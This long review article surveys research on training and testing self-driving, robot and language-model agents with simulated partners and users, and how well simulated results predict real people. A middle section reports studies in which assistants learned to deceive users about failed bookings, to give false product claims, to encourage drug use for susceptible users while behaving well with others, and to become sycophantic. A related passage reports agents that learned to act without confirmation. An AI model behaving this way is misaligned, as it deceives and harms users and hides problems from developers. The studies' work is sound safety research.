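An agent can learn a convention that works with copies of itself and fails only when the partner changes. The researchers built 63 encounters in which two copies of one driver approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop line changed who yielded in only one encounter, so the copies were evidently using something other than the line to decide who went first.

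A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The test doesn't show whether the agent would brake in time if that person kept going, but tests with rule-based traffic give some reason for concern. In CARLA, the car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming toward it, and both stopped and stayed stuck. In another simulator, 11% of 56 failures happened when the car moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit from the side or behind, whereas a copy of the driver might have made room for it.

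The two causes can also combine. Nothing in the reward favored the car on the main road, so self-play could produce its own rule of priority. The researchers say they have no general way to define yielding at a stop line in a reward, and they suggest adding human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

The simulated pedestrians were even less realistic than the simulated drivers, because they followed fixed paths and never reacted. At crosswalks, the car stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14% of cases, drove across in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. The researchers count passing behind as yielding. It is safe if the pedestrian keeps walking, as the simulated ones always did, but a real person who sees the car may stop or step back.

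### GIGAFLOW's stronger results

The Tartu drivers build on GIGAFLOW, a larger self-play system from 2025 that also learned without human driving data. The Tartu researchers list GIGAFLOW's published results next to their own. On three sets of CARLA routes, GIGAFLOW scored 92 to 99 out of 100, and the Tartu drivers scored 17 to 30. GIGAFLOW also had almost no stop-sign violations. It collided in 0.43% of scenes with rule-based traffic, compared with 2.20% for the better Tartu driver and 0.61% for a replay of the original human driver.

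Self-play therefore doesn't always produce drivers that ignore stop signs. But GIGAFLOW's success is hard to trace to one cause. It learned from 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, used a model about ten times larger than the Tartu models, and had trained on CARLA maps. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, it also needed nine individually tuned reward terms. One of these may have covered stop signs, but the Tartu researchers found the published description contradictory on this point.

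GIGAFLOW also gave each car a different mix of rewards, so some drove cautiously and others assertively. This resembles hidden-utility self-play in Overcooked, where simulated partners have private goals. Distelzweig and colleagues think this variety narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. Researchers in Tartu varied the rewards in much the same way, but that wasn't enough.

In the Tartu training data, a careful driver apparently could not compensate for a careless one. Each car had its own collision penalty, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a penalty below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference.

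In self-play, GIGAFLOW drove more than three million simulated kilometers between collisions or departures from the road, so it is very safe among copies of itself. The tests in CARLA and with rule-based traffic are better evidence of transfer, but none included a live driver.

### Caution, and people who learn to expect it

As self-play drivers improve, their main problem can shift from crashing to yielding too much. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that most failures of a well-trained self-play driver are timeouts, in which it keeps giving way or gets stuck in a deadlock. Their method restarts a failed trip from an earlier moment and lets the same driver try again in several styles, from cautious to aggressive.

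CounterPlay keeps a new attempt only if the car arrives safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road, unless that vehicle previously did so at the same time or earlier. It then repeats the attempt with fresh randomness and trains the driver to behave that way in its normal style. With 1% of the original amount of training, this produced the best scores in all eight kinds of traffic in Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark.

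However, the other vehicles in the safety check run the same policy as the agent, though often in different styles. If a bolder move is safe only because they brake for it, it still passes the check, and the agent learns to go first, as the one at the junction did. Testing with rule-based and replayed traffic offers some protection if developers look at collision rates as well as scores.

The right amount of caution also depends on how people respond to automated cars, which none of these driving studies measured. The recordings don't show this either, because a person was driving the recording car.

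People may yield less to cars that always brake and keep a greater distance from cars they don't trust, and pedestrians may step out without checking. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results transfer to real roads. Answering it would require observing the same automated cars over time, on roads where people meet them regularly.

### Simulated people around robots

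Robots that work within arm's reach of people face similar problems, and human bodies are harder to simulate than cars. In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a simulated person in the robot's workspace in one of three roles. An instructor shows or points to what the robot should do, a collaborator hands over objects or handles them with the robot, and an intruder interferes with the task. The researchers describe HRIBench as a complement to Habitat 3.0, which covers collaboration in simulated homes, and HandoverSim, which covers handovers at close range.

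Liu and colleagues adapted three robot models with 50 simulated examples per task and tested each on ten new ones. The best model succeeded in 53% of instructor tests and 50% of collaborator tests, but all three succeeded in only 10% of intruder tests. The highest safety score, which combines measures such as avoiding collisions and recovering from disruption, was close to 1 in the instructor and collaborator tests and 0.735 in the intruder tests.

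The robots followed the prescribed order of steps perfectly in the intruder tests. They failed because they often kept following their original plan after the person interfered, sometimes coming unsafely close to them. These results measure safety more directly than the success rates do, although the person is simulated.

The intruder's movements are fixed in advance and identical for every robot. This makes the comparison fair, but as in log replay, the simulated person doesn't react to the robot. A real person who sees a robot arm approaching may pull back, freeze or push it away.

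Liu and colleagues also discarded most of their simulated movements, keeping the 786 of 2,000 that passed their checks. They rejected scenes in which bodies passed through objects, the camera view was unusable, or the steps came in the wrong order. Some of this filtering is necessary for a working test, but real people do stand in the robot's line of sight and perform steps out of order. Some of the rejected scenes could therefore make useful safety tests, as could the games that Carroll and colleagues left out of their Overcooked results.

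The HRIBench paper warns that the benchmark "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation". Simulated bodies don't reproduce the full variety and ambiguity of human movement, and HRIBench approximates contact from the positions of hands and objects without simulating it in physical detail. One model's perfect safety score in the collaborator tests therefore doesn't show that it would be safe to hand it a real object.

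In a small experiment with a physical robot arm, Liu and colleagues tested whether the simulated examples help outside the simulator. They chose one task for each role and recorded 20 real demonstrations of each task. They trained one version of a model on the real demonstrations alone, and another on simulated examples first and then on the same demonstrations. Each version attempted each task ten times.

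| Task | Real demonstrations only | Simulated examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering an object in response to gestures | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Retrieving an object from a box together | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Placing an object despite interference | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The total rose from 3 successes in 30 attempts to 13, which is encouraging for so few real demonstrations. But the second version also had more practice overall. Without a third version trained on simulated tasks that involve no people, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the simulated people and how much from extra practice with the arm. The comparison also reports only task success, so it doesn't show whether either version was less likely to hit someone.

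## Assistants trained with simulated users, then tested with people

A robot arm or a car can injure someone directly, while a language-model assistant more often does damage by acting on a wrong guess or giving bad advice. Developers often train these assistants with a user simulator, a language model that writes the human side of the conversation. A few groups have then tested the assistants with real people.

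### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a typical version of this training:

1. **Set a hidden intent.** The simulator receives a short description $z$ of what the user wants, such as turning a website into a PDF. The assistant never sees it.
2. **Hold a conversation.** The simulator writes a message $u_1$, the assistant replies with $a_1$, and they continue for up to five exchanges.
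3. **Score it.** Two other language models act as judges. They read the conversation and the hidden intent, and each rates the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward $R$.
4. **Update the assistant.** The assistant holds five conversations from the same starting point, and the training method compares their rewards.

The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives conversation $i$ the credit

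$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. Training makes replies with positive credit more likely and replies with negative credit less likely. If the rewards are 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7, every reply in the worst conversation gets a credit of −1.8 and every reply in the two best gets +0.9. A single bad reply therefore lowers the credit of all the good ones around it.

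As in Overcooked, the agent learns a best response to a frozen partner. But here the judges also replace the user's opinion, so the assistant can learn bad habits from errors in either the simulated user or the judges.

### Role-playing and fine-tuned simulators

The usual simulator is a general-purpose language model instructed to role-play a user. Using instructions from an earlier project, CollabLLM, Suh and colleagues tell the model to stay in character, make occasional mistakes and start with vague requests. This approach needs no human data, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that such simulators are too cooperative and rarely show realistic frustration.

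The alternative is to fine-tune a model on messages that real users wrote. This is behavior cloning applied to messages instead of moves. The model learns to predict the user's next message from the hidden intent and the conversation so far. Suh and colleagues used about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models. Their simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, a weakness similar to that of the Overcooked clones that walked into walls. When this happened, the researchers made it try again with more randomness.

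*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely role-playing and fine-tuned simulators resemble real users. The largest role-playing Gemma model scored 0.51 on a comparison of text features, where 1 is a perfect match, and a fine-tuned model of the same size scored 0.86. Larger role-playing models matched people less well than the smallest one did, while larger fine-tuned models matched them better.

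Fine-tuning made much less difference to the timing of complaints. The same two models scored similarly (72 and 74 out of 100) at criticizing the assistant when real users had done so, and a role-playing Gemini model scored 79. That score may be inflated because Gemini also labeled the complaints. Well-timed objections may matter more than lifelike wording for teaching an assistant to accept correction.

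### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulator. They compared four:

- basic role-play, in which the model writes every user message;
- role-play that starts from a real user's opening message;
- role-play with a real opening and varied personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist;
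- the fine-tuned simulator, which also starts from a real opening.

In the human study that followed, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from it for at least five exchanges. The assistants included the untrained one and those trained with basic role-play and with the fine-tuned simulator. Ties count as half a win.

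| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with basic role-play therefore brought no detectable benefit to people, although the assistant's score with its simulated training partner had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Participants often found this assistant's writing stiff and full of bullet points, and described the writing of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal.

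The human study left out the two better versions of role-play, so it probably overstates how much worse role-play is in general. Those versions were tested on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, where other language models check each reply against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with basic role-play won 55.4% of the time against the untrained assistant. A real opening raised this to 59.9%, and personas raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time.

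Part of that advantage may come from seeing real messages rather than from practicing whole conversations. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies within recorded human conversations. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but WildBench also tests single replies, which favors this approach. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. No human users tried the single-reply assistant.

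### Changing the simulated user

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator, including one that no assistant had trained with. That simulator was fine-tuned on later conversations with different OpenAI models. Each row of the table is a simulator, and each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it trained with. Scores are comparable only within a row, since some simulators are easier to satisfy than others.

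| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Basic role-play | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored almost the same when basic role-play was the user, but 9.6 points apart when the fine-tuned simulator was. A developer who used basic role-play for both training and testing would have missed the difference that people later noticed, while also testing with the fine-tuned simulator would have revealed it.

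The test with other simulators predicted the ranking correctly but not the size of the improvement. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play scored 12 points above the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two. A plausible reason is that the same two judge models supplied both the training reward and these test scores, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that those models score highly.

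When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the difference between the assistants also grew as conversations got longer. Scores fell in later exchanges, and they fell faster for the assistant trained with role-play than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. With a role-playing user, the difference stayed roughly constant. In the human study, the advantage of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow with each exchange, but there were too few choices per exchange to be sure. Theory predicts a growing difference when early mistakes lead to situations that never came up in training.

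Replacing the role-playing persona simulator's 14-billion-parameter model with a newer one of 32 billion changed the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 61.3% to 63.3% on WildBench, a difference that could be chance. For the fine-tuned simulator, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised that win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%, though going from 7 to 14 billion made little difference. A stronger model may write more fluent messages that are no more like a person's. These size comparisons include no results with real people.

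### CollabLLM, where role-play helped people

An earlier study got better results from role-play. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, then tested it with 201 people on similar writing tasks. Compared with the untrained model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, and people rated their documents higher. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

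Since Suh and colleagues copied the role-play instructions from this project, the instructions can't explain the different outcomes. Much else differed:

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion parameters |
| Role-playing model | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
| Reward | Simulated outcome of each reply | Helpfulness of the whole conversation |
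| Human test | Rate one assistant over at least eight exchanges | Choose between two replies in each of at least five exchanges |

The reward is probably the most important of these. For each candidate reply $a_t$, CollabLLM simulates the next few exchanges and computes

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}\big],$$

averaged over the simulated continuations. In the writing tasks, $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how closely the finished document matches a real article that the simulated user has in mind. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. A clarifying question earns nothing by itself, but it earns credit if the simulated answer leads to a better document. The real article also ties the reward to something a person wrote, even though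 the user is simulated.

How people tested the assistants may also have mattered. When two replies appear side by side, a question can look worse than a finished draft, even if asking would save work later. People who rate a single assistant over a longer conversation are more likely to notice that benefit. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the two studies show only that role-play can be enough with some designs and not with others.

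CollabLLM also learned to ask for missing information more often. After training on coding tasks, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions in a standard test set, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. In the study with people, some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

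Neither study with people measured harm. Participants judged preference, quality and engagement while writing low-stakes documents. An assistant can score well on all three while flattering people or acting without permission.

### Users who leave information out

Asking questions matters more when the assistant can change orders or make bookings. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained such agents with simulated customers whose replies arrived incomplete. Each sentence in a reply had a fixed chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The simulated customer still had all the information and treated the message as delivered.

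The table shows the percentage of tasks that the larger of the two agents completed when replies were intact and when each sentence in a reply had a 40% chance of being lost.

| Agent's training | Retail, complete | Retail, 40% lost | Bookings, complete | Bookings, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% lost | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

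Practice with incomplete replies did not make the agent better at handling them. Telling a booking agent to ask more made it ask five times as often after a lost sentence, but its success rate barely changed. Bao and colleagues also went back to points where information seemed to have been lost and made the agent ask once, which recovered 25% to 41% of the improvement that restoring the reply would have produced. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%, so the agents needed to know which gaps mattered for the task.

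Agents learn this poorly from standard GRPO because it gives a useful question and a pointless one the same credit if they occur in the same conversation. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down before each action what the task needed, what was missing and what it had tried. Their method compares turns from different conversations in which the agent wrote down the same situation, and gives a question extra credit if it led to a better result than the alternatives in that situation. With 40% of sentences lost, this raised the larger agent's success on bookings from 74.8% to 81.5%, based on a single training run.

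Their most direct evidence on safety comes from a side effect of ordinary training. When a retail customer's "yes" to a request for confirmation got lost, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with customers whose replies always arrived, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the final order records were correct, so asking again earned no reward.

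In these cases the customer had agreed, so going ahead did no damage. But the agent can't tell a lost "no" from a lost "yes", so it would probably go ahead after a refusal too. The new method's higher success rates don't show that it fixes this, since the benchmarks don't score whether an agent confirms before acting. Bao and colleagues ran no tests with real people. The agent can also see from their marker that something is missing, but a person who forgets a detail leaves no such sign.

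### Manipulation learned from simulated feedback

An assistant can also learn to please simulated users in ways that would hurt real ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the assistant learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

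Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize them from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Safeguards only partly worked. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it began talking users out of booking instead. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the assistant's results on standard safety tests but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy chats.

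Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they decided how the susceptible simulated users would react. The study therefore shows what training can do if such people exist. It doesn't show how many there are or whether the learned tactics would work on them.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained a shopping assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose, but the value of the purchases fell below zero, on a scale where buying something unsuitable counts as −1 and buying nothing counts as 0. In one case the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. To fix this, they simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating. In an online study with real people, this training improved both their satisfaction and the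 value they got. The researchers also recorded how often people regretted their decisions, so the study comes closer to measuring harm than the writing studies do, though the only harm it covers is bad purchases.

More recent simulators can also supply the reward. Naous and colleagues trained theirs to rate every reply, which matched the results of separate judges with less than half the computation. They limited the ratings to problems that a user could notice, which is realistic, but an assistant that falsely claimed a booking had succeeded would presumably still get a good rating.

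*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the work on targeting by hiding what users wanted. The researchers used an existing system for training empathetic assistants, in which about a quarter of the simulated users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied this share from 0% to 50% and tested the resulting assistants on 1,000 real Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of these people to be at fault.

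For every 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training, the share of at-fault authors whom the assistant told they were not in the wrong rose by 3 to 4 points. To find out whether it had become worse at recognizing fault or just more lenient, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault authors it endorses, $F$ the share of at-fault authors it endorses, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

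$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means the assistant separates the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it endorses people more readily. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0 to 50% lowered $c$ by about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the judge, and did not lower $d'$. The assistant still distinguished who was at fault but became more lenient with everyone. Endorsement of at-fault authors rose by 11 points even when they asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't.

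When simulated users stated their wishes during training, the assistant mostly behaved as Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed nearly everyone who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others who were at fault. Most real users don't say they want validation, so the general leniency may be the more common problem.

The Reddit posts are real, but the people who wrote them never saw the replies, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on them. Five of six publicly released empathetic models that Zhang and colleagues could test were also more lenient than their original versions toward posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Other differences in training could explain this. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy showed little or no change in the researchers' own Qwen models, so a developer who relied on those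 tests would have missed the problem.

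## Do simulated users predict what happens to real users?

Developers also use simulated users to check finished assistants before release. A few research groups have tested how reliable these checks are by comparing how the same assistant performs with simulated users and with real people.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared simulated users with real ones on medical advice. They asked 1,298 UK adults to each imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants chose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual sources at home, mostly search engines and health websites.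 Doctors had set the correct answers in advance.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then repeated the experiment with simulated patients. GPT-4o played every patient and consulted one of the same three models before answering. The researchers told it that it had no medical knowledge and must not invent symptoms.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
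|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The choice of care is fairly close to a safety outcome, because someone who needs an ambulance and stays at home could die. People who used a model chose no better than the control group and were worse at identifying medical conditions.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their rate when working alone. One reason is that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. An even larger loss came afterward, when roughly half of the people who were shown a relevant condition didn't include one in their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of them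 correct, and people could hardly tell which ones to believe.

The models also gave dangerously inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated patients reproduced about half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing care. A likely reason is that GPT-4o can still judge which suggestion fits the symptoms, whatever medical knowledge it is instructed to have. The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

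A simulator that overrates every assistant could still help a developer find the scenarios that people will find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting lines that predict people's accuracy in each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios in simulation corresponds to a 10-point difference with people. For the choice of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios people would find hard.

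The slopes for choosing care are shallow partly because the simulated scores are all-or-nothing, which exaggerates the differences between scenarios. The estimates are also imprecise because each line is fitted to only ten scenarios. The study therefore rules out close agreement, but a modest relationship is still possible. It also tested only one way of simulating patients, and its participants were imagining their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to explain it clearly.

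### Newer medical assistants

The three models in that experiment date from 2024, and current ones have far more medical knowledge. No known study repeats the whole comparison with newer models. Many recent tests don't include users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended too little care. The paper cautions that such results don't establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised. The 2024 models did much better without users than with them, so tests without users can't show whether newer models still have that gap.

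*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists with diagnoses that participants later reported from their own doctors. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version.

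An assistant can therefore recover much of what people leave out at first. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's diagnosis, while Bean and colleagues scored the person's final answer. A better interview doesn't help someone who reads the correct diagnosis but chooses a different one, and the Fitbit study doesn't show how often that happened. It also used no simulated patients, so it can't show whether simulation has become more reliable.

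Making simulated patients less articulate might bring them closer to real ones. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots and found wide differences in how people communicate and express emotion. They then built a simulator that controls medical content separately from emotion and style, and used it to test four models with five kinds of patient. Communication style could significantly change how urgent a model rated a case, an effect that a test with one calm, cooperative patient would miss.

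### Customers who are too easy to serve

Researchers can check whether a customer service task succeeded by looking at the company's records. τ-bench, a widely used test, does this with an agent that changes orders and bookings for a simulated customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer on τ-bench's 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

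They summarized the comparison in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which averages six parts:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}\big).$$

$D_1$ to $D_4$ cover how customers talk, how they give information, how they handle clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each is an average over several measured habits. If a habit appears at rate $M$ among simulated customers and $H$ among people, it scores

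$$100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For instance, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. ECE (expected calibration error) is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, calculated within groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

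The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Because people also differ from one another, the researchers compared separate groups of human customers with each other in the same way and got a score of 92.7.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
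| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job too easy. Real customers often sent very short messages (29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o) and let the agent find out the details. Simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once. When the agent made a mistake, real customers sometimes got angry, while simulated customers were more likely to politely suggest that the agent try something else.

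The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect about 22 failures per 100 tasks but see about 36 with people. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

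The overall index may not be the best guide to choosing a simulator for a safety check, because it gives politeness as much weight as the success rate. GPT-4o scored only 71.2 overall, but its success rates were closer to the human ones than DeepSeek-V3.1's (an average error of 0.096 against 0.119). For comparison, two groups of people differed by 0.081.

In the study, human customers thought the task had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what people care about, and τ-bench is known to contain some faulty tasks. But customers can't see the company's database, so some may have left believing in a refund or booking that didn't exist. That would be a different safety problem, and neither the customers' ratings nor the automatic score is enough to show how often it happened.

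Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its success-rate error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

### Different simulators and different people

An agent's score can also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the 115 retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. It completed 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

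The researchers then chose 18 tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, from tasks that had failed in all five simulated attempts to tasks that had always succeeded. By design, the average simulated success rate was 50%. Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time. These averages are close because overestimates at some levels largely offset underestimates at others. When compared level by level, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. People succeeded in 31% of the tasks that had never worked in simulation, and in only 39% of those that had worked 60% of the time.

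Some of the error at the extremes may be chance. A task that succeeds 30% of the time has about a one in six chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have gone better in a second round with the same simulator. This kind of chance doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because everyone drew tasks from the same set of 18. The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34, about 40 in each group.

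| Participants | Average error of the simulation (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but it did between speakers of the two American dialects when the researchers included all ages. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, for whom the agent succeeded on 52.1% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers. A single simulated success rate can't show this gap, and it is least accurate for the people the agent serves worst.

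In the study, the agent sometimes took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as returning the wrong item, which is close to real harm. This happened in 32% of tasks with simulated users, 25% with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation therefore overstated the error rate for Standard American English speakers and understated it for African American Vernacular English speakers.

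Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 25% of those with people. Most failures with people began with the customer, for instance through a misunderstanding or a partly followed instruction. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and might never teach it to notice when a customer has misunderstood.

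### Where simulation predicted people well

Simulated users predict real outcomes better in some other settings. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes a simulator for testing AI systems that interview people for research. When the same AI systems interviewed simulated users and real people, the results correlated strongly (0.74 to 1) on 10 of 12 measures. The simulator was worse at predicting how people experienced the interview. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), scores from simulated users matched people's preferences between two assistants 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated users talked to the assistants much more often than people did, so simulated users don't have to behave realistically in every respect for their scores to match people's preferences.

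Both tests measured quality, not safety. Their results may have been better than the medical experiment's partly because an interviewer leads the conversation and the other person mainly answers. In the medical experiment, people had to decide what to mention, which suggestion to believe and what to do next. If this explanation is right, simulation will be least reliable for harms that depend on a person's own choices, such as staying at home with a serious illness.

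### Simulated people in crisis

The case for simulating users at risk of suicide is partly ethical, because researchers can't expose real ones to an untested chatbot just to find out whether it makes them worse. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) note in *VERA-MH* that even paying people to play such users raises ethical questions.

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. A language model plays 100 invented people with different levels of risk, including 10 with none. Another model judges the conversations by answering up to 35 narrow questions about whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the person toward human help, and avoided encouraging harm.

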